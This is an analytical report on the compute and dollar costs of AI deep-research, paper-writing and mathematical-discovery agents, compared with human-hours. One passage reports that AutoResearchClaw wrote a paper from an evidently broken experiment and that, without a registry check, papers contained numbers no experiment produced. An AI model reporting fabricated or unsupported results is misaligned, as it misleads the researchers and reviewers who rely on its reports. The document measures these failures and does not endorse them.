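A conversion factor in dollars is the agent's cost to reach a given score divided by the human-hours needed to reach it, so it contains the same information as human-relative cost. METR notes that this ratio is the same at every score only when the agent's curve is a constant multiple of the human's. GPT-5's hourly cost in Ord's analysis and Opus 4.8's on NanoGPT both changed severalfold along the curve, so neither model has a single conversion factor, and the factor varies with the size of the task and the quality required.

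A budget or forecast should use the cost per accepted result, including failed runs and review, at the task length and quality the work requires. If a project can be divided into shorter tasks, it should use the cost at the shorter length, plus the cost of the time spent dividing the work and combining the results. The expenditure horizon is a poor point to report as the price of AI work, because an agent at that point costs as much as a person. The sweet spot is too favorable, because it gives the price of the tasks that suit the model best.

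The choice of task length can change a forecast by about an order of magnitude. By Ord's figures, $1 million buys GPT-5 work equivalent to about 77,000 human-hours on 45-minute tasks, but only 8,300 on two-hour tasks. These amounts don't account for the cost of failed runs.

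## Literature review and deep-research agents

A deep-research agent takes a question, searches the web or a collection of papers, and writes a report with citations. Several developers have published their agents' resource use per report, but there are few measurements of how long people take to do the same work. A report also costs little to produce compared with having a person check it.

### From question to report

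Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan separately in case its working history outgrows the context window. It then starts three to five subagents, which search for different parts of the answer, read what they find and search again. They return only their findings to the lead agent, which can start more subagents if something is missing. Finally, a citation agent searches the documents and the report for the passage that supports each claim, so the system may process the same page more than once.

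Anthropic found that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as a chat. If a chat used 20,000 tokens (an assumed figure), a multi-agent report would use about 300,000. Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic added prompt rules that match effort to the task. Finding a simple fact gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research gets more than ten subagents.

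Reading usually accounts for most of the tokens, and some systems compress the text before it reaches the main model. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, does this. The agent turns a question into keywords, collects papers and cuts them into passages of about 2,250 tokens. A model summarises the 30 most promising passages in 200 to 400 tokens each and scores their relevance. The answering model receives only the best 5 to 15 summaries. In one round, the system reads about 67,500 tokens of passages, but 15 summaries of 300 tokens add only 4,500 to the final prompt. If there is too little evidence, the agent can search again or follow citations from the papers that proved useful.

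### Tokens and dollars per report

Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* gives estimates for two versions. A typical task on the standard version takes about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. The larger version may use up to 160 searches, 900,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens. In both versions, 50–70% of the input tokens are cached.

If each of the 80 searches had added 3,000 tokens to a single record that the model reread every time, the input would have come to 9.7 million tokens, so the agent probably runs searches in batches or keeps them in separate records. Token counts also exclude search fees. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches on a low-cost Gemini model, so 80 searches would cost $1.12, over a third of even the highest estimate for a standard task.

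*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 144 questions from 24 subject areas. For each question, it used a tree of related facts built from Wikipedia and measured how much of the tree each agent's report covered. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 57% coverage. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research reached 49% at $2.13 per report, and Perplexity's agent reached 46% at about a quarter of that price. The benchmark has no pass mark, so these are prices per report, not per successful report. Reports can also include useful facts that aren't in the Wikipedia tree, so 57% coverage doesn't mean that 43% of what mattered was missing.

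| System | Task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | Report | $1 to $3 |
| Gemini Deep Research Max | Longer report | $3 to $7 |
| o3 Deep Research | Report | $2.13 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Report | $0.56 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Report | $0.21 |
| PaperQA2 (2024) | One question | $1 to $3 |

None of these costs is paired with an estimate of how long a person would take to do the same work. If a standard Gemini report replaced four hours of a researcher's work, it would use about 78,000 tokens and cost 25 to 75 cents for each of those hours. If it replaced only half an hour, both hourly figures would be eight times as high.

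### Short questions with a human comparison

Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with people on multiple-choice questions about details buried in recent biology papers. The people had doctorates or were studying for them, and could use any tools except AI. They got 67.7% of the questions right and PaperQA2 got 66.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions, but 85% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 74% for people.

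The study didn't time the people, but their pay gives a rough estimate of how long they took. They earned $3 to $12 per question and, by their own estimates of the hours they spent, $50 to $100 an hour. This implies 2 to 14 minutes per question, or somewhat longer for those who also received a completion bonus. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per attempt, or $1.50 to $4.50 per correct answer. That works out to $6 to $140 per hour of human work, and the top of that range is more than the people earned.

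FutureHouse also used PaperQA2 to look for contradictions in the literature. It extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers, checked every claim against other papers, and flagged 2.3 contradictions per paper. Experts agreed with 70% of a sample, which suggests 1.6 real contradictions per paper. If checking a claim cost as much as answering a question, each of these cost $21 to $64 to find. There is no obvious way to convert this work to human-hours, because hardly anyone would check every claim in 93 papers by hand.

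### EpiBench

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both human time and tokens on the same literature tasks. Each of the 102 tasks is a chain of questions, usually four to six, about papers on computer vision and machine learning. The solver has to find the papers from hints, read values from their figures and tables, and combine the evidence to answer a final question. Models have to answer that final question without tools, using only what they have already collected. They solve a task only if they answer every question correctly.

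Two experts with doctorates in computer science needed 39 hours for the whole set, or an average of 23 minutes per task. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, an open model, used 56.7 million tokens, or about 1.5 million per expert-hour, but solved only 12.75% of the tasks. If those tasks took the experts the average time, the model completed 5 hours of work and used 11.4 million tokens per expert-hour.

The table shows the same correction for four of the eight models, with Opus 5.5 prices for all of them and an assumed 95% of input read from the cache.

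| Model | Tokens per expert-hour attempted | Tasks solved | Tokens per expert-hour solved | Output tokens per expert-hour solved | Cost per expert-hour solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 1.5 million | 12.75% | 11.4 million | 250,000 | $9.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 0.3 million | 13.73% | 2.2 million | 250,000 | $5.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 million | 35.35% | 2.7 million | 140,000 | $3.70 |
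| GPT-5.2 | 0.6 million | 39.60% | 1.5 million | 130,000 | $3.20 |

The output token figures all fall within Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to a million tokens for GPT-5 on an hour of software work. The totals vary much more, mainly because some models processed far more input than others. The two Qwen models solved about the same number of tasks, yet one used five times as many tokens as the other.

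These factors are probably too low for hard tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 58% of the easy tasks and 29% of the hard ones, and the easy ones presumably took people less time than average. Charging the experts for their own failures works in the other direction. They solved 85% of the tasks, so the factor falls by about 15% if their hours include the unsuccessful ones. (The exact figure, 85.11%, matches 80 out of 94, so Dong and colleagues may not have scored the experts on all 102 tasks.)

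Small error rates add up over a chain of questions. GPT-5.2 answered 88% of the earlier questions correctly and 59% of the final ones. If errors were independent, it would complete a chain of five about 35% of the time, close to its actual 40%. Some of the failures are due to the ban on tools in the final question, since models did considerably better when they could reopen the papers. An agent in ordinary use can reopen them, so its factor might be lower.

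Dong and colleagues conclude that agents already do this work much faster than people, but their results vary by model. GPT-5.2 finished the set in 10 hours and took 15 minutes per solved task, compared with 27 minutes for the experts. Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct took two hours per solved task.

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 steps per question improved the success rate, but going from 10 to 15 barely changed it. By contrast, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. More searching helps when the right page is hard to find, but it does little for a model that has the page and misreads the graph, which was a common kind of error for GPT-5.2.

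### Why so many tokens cost so little

Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct took in 1.4 million tokens per hour of expert work, while a person can read about 24,000 in an hour. Agents read whole papers and reread them at each step, whereas an expert would go straight to a table.

Most of this text is input, which is cheaper than output because it takes less chip time per token. Before any discount for caching, an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token on Opus 5.5 and a sixth as much on Google's low-cost model. With 95% of the input cached, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct's tokens would cost an average of 81 cents per million at Opus 5.5 prices, compared with $20 per million for output tokens alone.

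Developers can also give the reading to a smaller model. *DeepFact* (2026) describes an agent that checks claims in research reports, using up to 40 sources. GPT-4.1 mini summarises the documents, and GPT-4.1, which is five times the price, judges the evidence. *Idea2Prior* (2026) describes a system that looks for earlier papers on a research idea, using about 299,000 input and 89,000 output tokens per task. Those tokens would cost $2.98 at Opus 5.5 prices without caching. In a separate sample of nine queries, the system cost 9 cents per task.

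This saving has limits. Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 was less accurate with summaries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B than with no summaries.

### A full systematic review

A systematic review aims to find every study on a question by following a written protocol, usually with two people screening the papers independently. The work can take a team months. In an invented example, an abstract takes a minute, a full paper takes 15 minutes, and extracting the data from each included study takes two hours. Two people do every step, and a model likewise makes two passes.

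| Step | Items | Human-hours | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen abstracts | 4,000 | 133 | 5.6 million |
| Read full papers | 200 | 100 | 6.4 million |
| Extract data | 40 | 160 | 2.0 million |
| Total | | 393 | 14.0 million |

This comes to about 36,000 tokens per human-hour, compared with 1.5 million for GPT-5.2 on EpiBench. The model processes each document separately, so it never rereads a growing record. The whole job would cost about $94 at Opus 5.5 prices, or 24 cents per human-hour, even without caching. Planning the review, analysing the data and writing it up might take another 300 human-hours, and a fixed series of steps is less suited to that work.

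Missed studies are the main risk. If the model keeps 95% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage and 95% at the full-paper stage, it loses about 4 of the 40. Telling the model to keep anything doubtful would partly fix this. If that sent another 158 papers to the full-paper stage, reading them would take two people 79 hours but add only about $25 to the cost of running the model.

Current agents are further from complete coverage than this example assumes. *MedProbeBench* (2026) tested AI systems on writing medical guidelines, which also depend on gathering all the relevant evidence. Deep-research agents averaged 0.435 out of 1 on its measure of claim coverage. The best agent scored 0.631 overall, while ordinary models with a search tool reached 0.529 for 3 to 10 cents per task. Agents that are good at finding papers may not be good at the later steps. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of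 scientific research tests, found that OpenAI Deep Research and FutureHouse's Falcon did well on literature questions but couldn't perform the full range of research tasks.

### Checking the citations

The reports in *MedProbeBench* ran to between 12,000 and 17,000 tokens, which take 30 to 43 minutes to read, and checking the sources takes longer. FutureHouse's WikiCrow, which uses PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about genes, produced an article of about 1,200 words for $4.48. Experts found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements had citations that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% for matching Wikipedia articles. Readers still can't tell which statements are unsupported without checking the citations.

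If such an article makes 40 cited statements and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. At $75 an hour, that costs $150, over 30 times the cost of the article. A spot check is cheaper but unreliable. If five of the 40 citations are bad, checking ten at random has a 22% chance of finding none of them, and even if it finds one or two, most of the bad ones remain.

Models can do some of the checking for much less money. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), several models looked for errors in the records of deep-research runs, using 5,600 to 53,000 tokens per run, which costs 2 to 76 cents at Opus 5.5 prices. It is hard to know when to trust the result. When experts judged possible contradictions without seeing the FutureHouse system's reasoning, they agreed with one another 76% of the time but with the system only 60% of the time. The 70% agreement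 in the earlier sample may therefore be too high, since those experts had read the system's argument first.

Checking citations also can't reveal a study the agent never found. To look for omissions, a person has to search the literature again, repeating much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

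## Complete research papers written by AI

End-to-end research systems take a topic and return a complete manuscript, with experiments, figures and references. Developers have put the model cost at $3 to $30 per manuscript, which is less than a researcher is paid for half an hour. An accepted paper or a useful result can cost hundreds of times as much.

### From topic to manuscript

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that divides the work into 23 stages. It first turns the topic into a specific goal, searches for papers, summarises the relevant ones and looks for gaps. Three agents then debate what to test. One proposes bold hypotheses, another judges whether they can be tested with the available hardware and time, and the third looks for flaws. The system then merges their arguments into two to four testable hypotheses.

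Next, the system designs the experiments, writes the code and runs it in an isolated environment. If the code crashes, the system reads the error, writes a fix and tries again. Three more agents debate the results. Depending on the outcome, the system starts writing the paper, adjusts the experiment or forms new hypotheses.

The system stores every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. After drafting the paper, the system generates several reviews of it and revises it. A program then rejects the paper if a number in the abstract or results doesn't match the registry, and other checks look up each reference in publication databases.

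### Tokens at each stage

In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how many tokens AutoResearchClaw and their own system, EEM, used on 25 small machine-learning topics. EEM keeps notes on the lessons from each experiment. If the notes don't settle whether a new direction is worth pursuing, it runs a pilot of up to two minutes before committing to a full experiment. Both systems used GPT-5.3-Codex, but the costs in the table are calculated at Opus 5.5 prices without caching.

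| Stage | AutoResearchClaw input | Output | Cost | EEM input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53,581 | 27,003 | $0.75 | 48,064 | 28,314 | $0.76 |
| Experiments | 265,000 | 209,330 | $5.25 | 230,240 | 156,984 | $4.06 |
| Writing | 227,612 | 60,758 | $2.13 | 220,353 | 62,902 | $2.14 |
| Total | 546,193 | 297,091 | $8.13 | 498,657 | 248,200 | $6.96 |

AutoResearchClaw used about 843,000 tokens per topic and EEM about 747,000. AutoResearchClaw read fewer than two tokens for each token it wrote, compared with 294 in the coding records that Zhu and colleagues collected. This is probably because each of its stages receives only the files it needs instead of the record of the whole run.

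A paper's length is a poor guide to the number of tokens used to produce it. AutoResearchClaw's section targets total 4,550 to 6,400 words, or about 6,100 to 8,500 tokens. The system writes 35 to 49 times as many tokens in total, and the writing stages alone produce 7 to 10 times the paper's length. Debate between agents adds to the total. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of debating agents from three to five, token use rose by 67%, but the hypotheses became only 8% more varied.

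EEM scored 0.674 out of 1 on the benchmark, which uses AI judges, compared with 0.596 for AutoResearchClaw. Some of that gap may not be real, because Wei and colleagues probably copied the scores for AutoResearchClaw and two other systems from Liu and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the systems. The scores in the two papers match to the third decimal place. EEM saves only $1.17 worth of tokens per topic, and it can't save much on chips on this benchmark because every topic runs on one processor core in under ten minutes. On research that needs days of training, avoiding one bad experiment would save far more.

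### What the price leaves out

The best-known price is from 2024, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist could write a paper for about $15. Later prices are in a similar range except where the research was much more ambitious:

| System | Price | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | About $15 per paper | Chip time, human-written code templates, papers that reviewers would reject |
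| AutoResearchClaw (2026) | $3 to $15 per run | Chip time, failed runs, human guidance |
| meta-pipe (2026) | $15 to $30 per meta-analysis | Human oversight, correcting errors |
| Agents on unpublished questions (2026) | About $1,000 to $3,000 per paper | Chip time, pilot runs, expert review |

*meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that combines the results of 5 to 10 medical studies into one analysis. Based on token prices, its developers expect extracting data from the studies to cost $8 to $18 and writing the manuscript $1 to $3. They haven't measured these costs, and they haven't yet tested the system's accuracy.

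*From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), a paper on automated research on data systems, says that developers often report how well the final result performs but not what the search for it cost. Such a search can use billions of tokens. With the token mix that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a billion tokens would cost about $430 at Opus 5.5 prices. Testing each candidate system took about four hours and no tokens, so the search ran for weeks.

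Subscription fees can also understate the cost. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes agents that translated seven mathematics papers into proofs that a computer can check. The tokens would have cost $13,681 at list prices, or nearly $2,000 per paper, but the researchers paid about $1,200 in subscriptions. The agents wrote an average of 7.1 million tokens per paper, 24 times as many as AutoResearchClaw. Checking every step exactly makes a result more reliable, but writing a proof that passes can take far more work than writing a plausible manuscript.

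Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw on ten topics with different amounts of human guidance and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as an acceptance. The last column gives the model cost of all ten runs divided by the number of acceptances, assuming every run cost $3 to $15.

| Human guidance | Valid papers | Accepted | Model cost per accepted paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | $15 to $75 |
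| At three checkpoints | 10 | 5 | $6 to $30 |
| At the most important decisions | 8 | 7 | $4 to $21 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5 | $6 to $30 |

Guidance at the most important decisions worked best, but a person's time would cost more than the tokens. Liu and colleagues report 6 interventions in this mode in one part of the paper and 19 in another. At ten minutes each and $75 an hour, the interventions would cost about $110 to $340 per accepted paper. The guidance was scripted, so a live researcher might do better or worse.

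"Accepted" is also a weak standard here. In the one case that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the score came from the system's own quality check. Without guidance, AutoResearchClaw compared eight ways of testing a model and found exactly zero error for all of them. The experiment was almost certainly broken, but the system wrote the paper anyway. The zeros passed the registry check because they were real measurements, and the quality check gave the paper a 4.

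Retrying helped less than expected. If two papers in ten succeed and attempts are independent, three attempts per topic should produce at least one passing paper on about five topics in ten. In a separate test with three attempts per topic, only three topics had a passing paper. The tests aren't strictly comparable and the numbers are small, but some topics were probably too hard for the system.

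The same test shows how a weak check makes papers appear to need less compute. Removing the registry check raised the number of accepted papers from three to five, which lowered the number of runs per accepted paper from 10 to 6. But three of the five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. Counting only the other two, the test took 15 runs per paper, up from 10 with the check.

### Conference reviewers

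Human reviewers have accepted a few AI-written papers. Sakana's next version, AI Scientist-v2, no longer needed code templates. In 2025, it produced three manuscripts that went to blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and its submitters withdrew it, as they had agreed to. The same year, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

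These acceptances don't give a success rate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer who submits enough mediocre papers will probably get one accepted. Chance affects people's papers too, so their rejected work should also be counted.

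### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was whether changes to a language model's parameters can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for chips. The researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

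The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The author who reviewed it called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

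The first agent spent a little over $1,000, just over a third of its budget, and the second spent about $1,230. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways. GPU time costs extra. For example, 300 GPU-hours at $2 an hour would add $600. Each agent also had a $60 credit for one paid AI review, which is about seven times the token cost of an entire AutoResearchClaw paper.

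A larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result. Both Opus agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with over half their money unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them the papers weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. However, Kirgis and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made the papers better than those from earlier pilot runs.

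Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches. Some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclosed, and they released the full reviews. Newer models might do better. The authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found some minor results interesting.

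### Kosmos and its months of work

Edison Scientific's Kosmos starts from a dataset and a research objective. In a run of up to 12 hours, it repeatedly launches agents that analyse the data or search the literature, and uses a shared store of findings to choose the next tasks. It then writes three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Kosmos* that one run does either 4.1 or 6.14 months of a scientist's work.

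The lower estimate comes from counting the system's activity. An average run read 1,500 papers and completed 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assumed that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis:

1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2 = 707 hours

At 174 working hours a month, that is 4.1 months. More than half of that time is reading, but a scientist wouldn't read 1,500 papers to answer one question. If 100 were enough, the total would fall to 357 hours, or about two months. The calculation also includes every analysis Kosmos ran, even those that produced nothing useful.

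The higher estimate is based on the findings. Seven academic groups that worked with Edison Scientific estimated how long they would have taken to reach the same results, and their average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. This is closer to the measure needed for a conversion factor, but the groups made their estimates after they had seen the answers.

By their estimates, the equivalent human time roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so the first five cycles matched about three months of human work and the next fifteen matched about three more. If every cycle uses the same amount of compute, matching an hour of human work took about three times as much compute in the later cycles as in the first five.

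Both estimates exclude the work researchers had done before Kosmos started. In one run, it received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice and was asked to explain why cooling had protected them from injury. It reached much the same conclusion as the original researchers, who had also designed the study and carried out the experiments.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by trying to reproduce them or find support in the literature. The percentages match these counts:

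| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos's interpretations are the least reliable part of its output and the part most likely to contain a discovery. Because there are only 19 of them, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. In the mouse study, Kosmos ruled out one chemical explanation using data that couldn't settle the question.

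If each of the 202 agent tasks in a run costs $1 to $4, the run would cost about $200 to $800, or 28 cents to $1.13 for each of the 707 hours. The per-task range is plausible because PaperQA2's literature searches cost $1 to $3 each. Checking the reports would cost more than the run. At 34 statements per report and half an hour per statement, checking three or four reports would take 51 to 68 hours and cost $3,800 to $5,100.

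### The price of one paper under three standards

The table gives the cost per human-hour for a finished manuscript, a workshop acceptance and a result that the field uses. The human-hours are assumed, because nobody timed people doing the same work.

| Standard | Evidence | Cost per result | Human-hours | Cost per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished manuscript | AutoResearchClaw, 8 valid papers from 10 runs | $4 to $19 | 40 | 9 to 47 cents |
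| Workshop acceptance | AI Scientist-v2, 1 of 3 submissions | $45 to $2,700 | 160 | 28 cents to $17 |
| Result the field uses | Kirgis and colleagues, no success in 3 runs | No upper limit; probably above $2,800 | 500 | Probably above $5.60 |

The first row works out to about 9,300 output tokens per human-hour, less than a tenth of the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 on software tasks. This suggests that a finished manuscript represents much less than 40 hours of competent research. Some of the manuscripts weren't really finished, either. Liu and colleagues checked 20 and found that all had the abstract in the wrong place and 17 had image captions formatted as section headings. Paying a researcher for an hour to fix such errors would cost more than all of the tokens.

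The cost in the second row depends on how many papers AI Scientist-v2 wrote and how long people spent choosing between them. Both figures assume that it cost $15 per paper, like its predecessor. The lower figure, $45, also assumes that it wrote only the three papers submitted. The upper figure assumes that people chose those three from 30 after reading each for an hour, in which case selection would cost $2,250 and the model $450.

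The last row uses acceptance at a leading conference instead of use by the field, which would be a higher standard. The three runs cost an average of about $1,750 each, excluding chips. A success rate of 63% would still produce three failures in a row 5% of the time, and would make the cost per accepted paper about $2,800. At a success rate of 5%, the cost would be $35,000, or $70 per human-hour, close to a researcher's pay of $75 an hour.

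The cost per result rises at least 150-fold from the first standard to the third, but the cost per human-hour may rise only 12-fold because the better result would also take a person longer. This comparison mixes different systems and kinds of research. There is no success rate for results that the field uses. Mitchener and colleagues describe four Kosmos findings as new contributions, but these are selected examples. Calculating a cost from such findings would require the spending on all runs, including those that found nothing, and several years of evidence on whether other scientists build on the results.

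## Evolutionary search and attempts on open problems

The compute needed to produce a result that a field can use is easiest to estimate when a program can check the result. Programs can check solutions to some open problems in mathematics and computing, and developers have published the number of calls, tokens or dollars used in several of their attempts. Human time is harder to estimate for these problems than for any other kind of work, because nobody had solved them before.

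### How the search works

Evolutionary search improves a program through many small changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's version in *AlphaEvolve*:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a scorer, which runs a candidate program and returns a number.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other past programs and their scores.
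3. A language model proposes a change to the parent.
4. The scorer runs the changed program.
5. The system stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2. Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents.

If the system always chose the current best program, the database would soon contain only near-copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. One is to run separate populations, called islands. The other is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

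For hard problems, the model usually writes a program that searches for an answer rather than one that states it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph with 50 points and as many edges as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best graph it can. One slow model call can therefore lead to millions of trials that each need little compute.

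### What sets the cost

The cost of a discovery is:

cost per discovery = n × (a + e × c) / p

Here n is the number of proposals in a search, a is the token cost of one proposal, e is the number of hours needed to score it, c is the price of an hour of computing, and p is the share of searches that find something new.

Suppose a search makes 2,000 proposals, and for each one the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000. At Opus 5.5 prices without caching, each proposal costs 8 cents and the search costs $160. Scoring each program for 100 seconds on an ordinary processor, at 5 cents an hour, adds only $3. But Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate. At that rate, scoring would take 200,000 hours and cost $10,000 at 5 cents an hour, or $400,000 on chips that cost $2 an hour. AlphaEvolve can reduce this by testing candidates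 on a small scale first. If nine-tenths of them fail a one-hour trial, the total falls to 22,000 hours.

FunSearch, DeepMind's system from 2023, needed millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from a stronger one. The saving in money is smaller than the drop in samples, because FunSearch changed at most 20 lines of code at a time and AlphaEvolve can change hundreds. If a sample grew from 200 tokens to 2,000, a thousandfold drop in samples would be a hundredfold drop in tokens. If each token also cost 30 times as much, the total cost would fall only about threefold.

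Georgiev and colleagues tested whether a stronger model is worth its price. On an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model therefore cost about 7 to 15 times less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions at any budget they tried. They also found that running 20 searches in parallel beat the published bound sooner than running two, but took more calls in total.

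An easy success costs a few dollars. Novikov and colleagues tried over 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known result on about 20% of them. At $160 a search, five searches per new record would cost $800. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours to set up each problem. Three hours at $75 an hour for each of five problems would add $1,125 per record, so preparation may cost more than inference. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about another 75% of the problems. Many of those results are probably already the best possible, in which case p is zero whatever the budget.

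The person who prepares the problem also affects n and p. AlphaEvolve always did much better with advice from an expert in the subject. In one case, it found only sets of points that were worse than those in the literature. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that better sets existed, its results improved at once and eventually matched them. An expert's hint can therefore replace a large amount of search, but no token count includes the hint.

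Counting calls also misses some of the computation in other systems. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), TTT-Discover updates the model's parameters for the problem it is working on, but AlphaEvolve does not. A conversion factor for TTT-Discover has to include this training, which usually takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 2 for inference. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another and compares open-source systems at matched budgets. This is a fair way to rank them, but estimating the compute per discovery also requires the size of the budget and the number of searches that found nothing.

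### FrontierMath Erdős

Evolutionary search suits problems that involve improving a number, but most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof. The best cost data on proof problems come from a set that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of them listed 652 as open in August 2026. He chose the 68 that seemed hardest and most interesting to him, including only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

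Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on the set. The agents had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. They had mathematical software and 476,000 papers but no internet access, and each attempt ended after $300 of inference or 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

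If every attempt had used its full budget, GPT-6 Astra's cost per solution would have been:

68 × $300 / 2 = $10,200

With the true cost of the two successes, the cost per solution is about $10,100. Two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The data are compatible with a rate from 0.4% to 10%, or from $84,000 down to $3,000 per solution.

The run also cost more than these figures. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each, and the whole run about $36,000 to $38,000. The run produced a third solution for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it exceeded the limit. Including it gives $12,000 to $13,000 per solution. The $10,200 is what each of the other two solutions would have cost if the run had stopped every attempt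 at an actual $300. That figure is approximate because the agent paced its work by a budget display, which still showed $140 left when actual spending reached $300.

At Opus 5.5 prices, $10,200 buys about 80 million output tokens with the token mix that Zhu and colleagues recorded, or 510 million if all the money is spent on output. A proof search probably falls between the two, since it involves both long reasoning and many tool calls.

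### Repeated attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and changes to the agent. They report these separately because the conditions varied. The table includes the official run:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
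| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers must be at least a fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture.

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Going from two solved problems to five cost about $200,000, or around $67,000 for each additional problem. Nearly all of the money went on failed attempts, and very little on repeat solutions.

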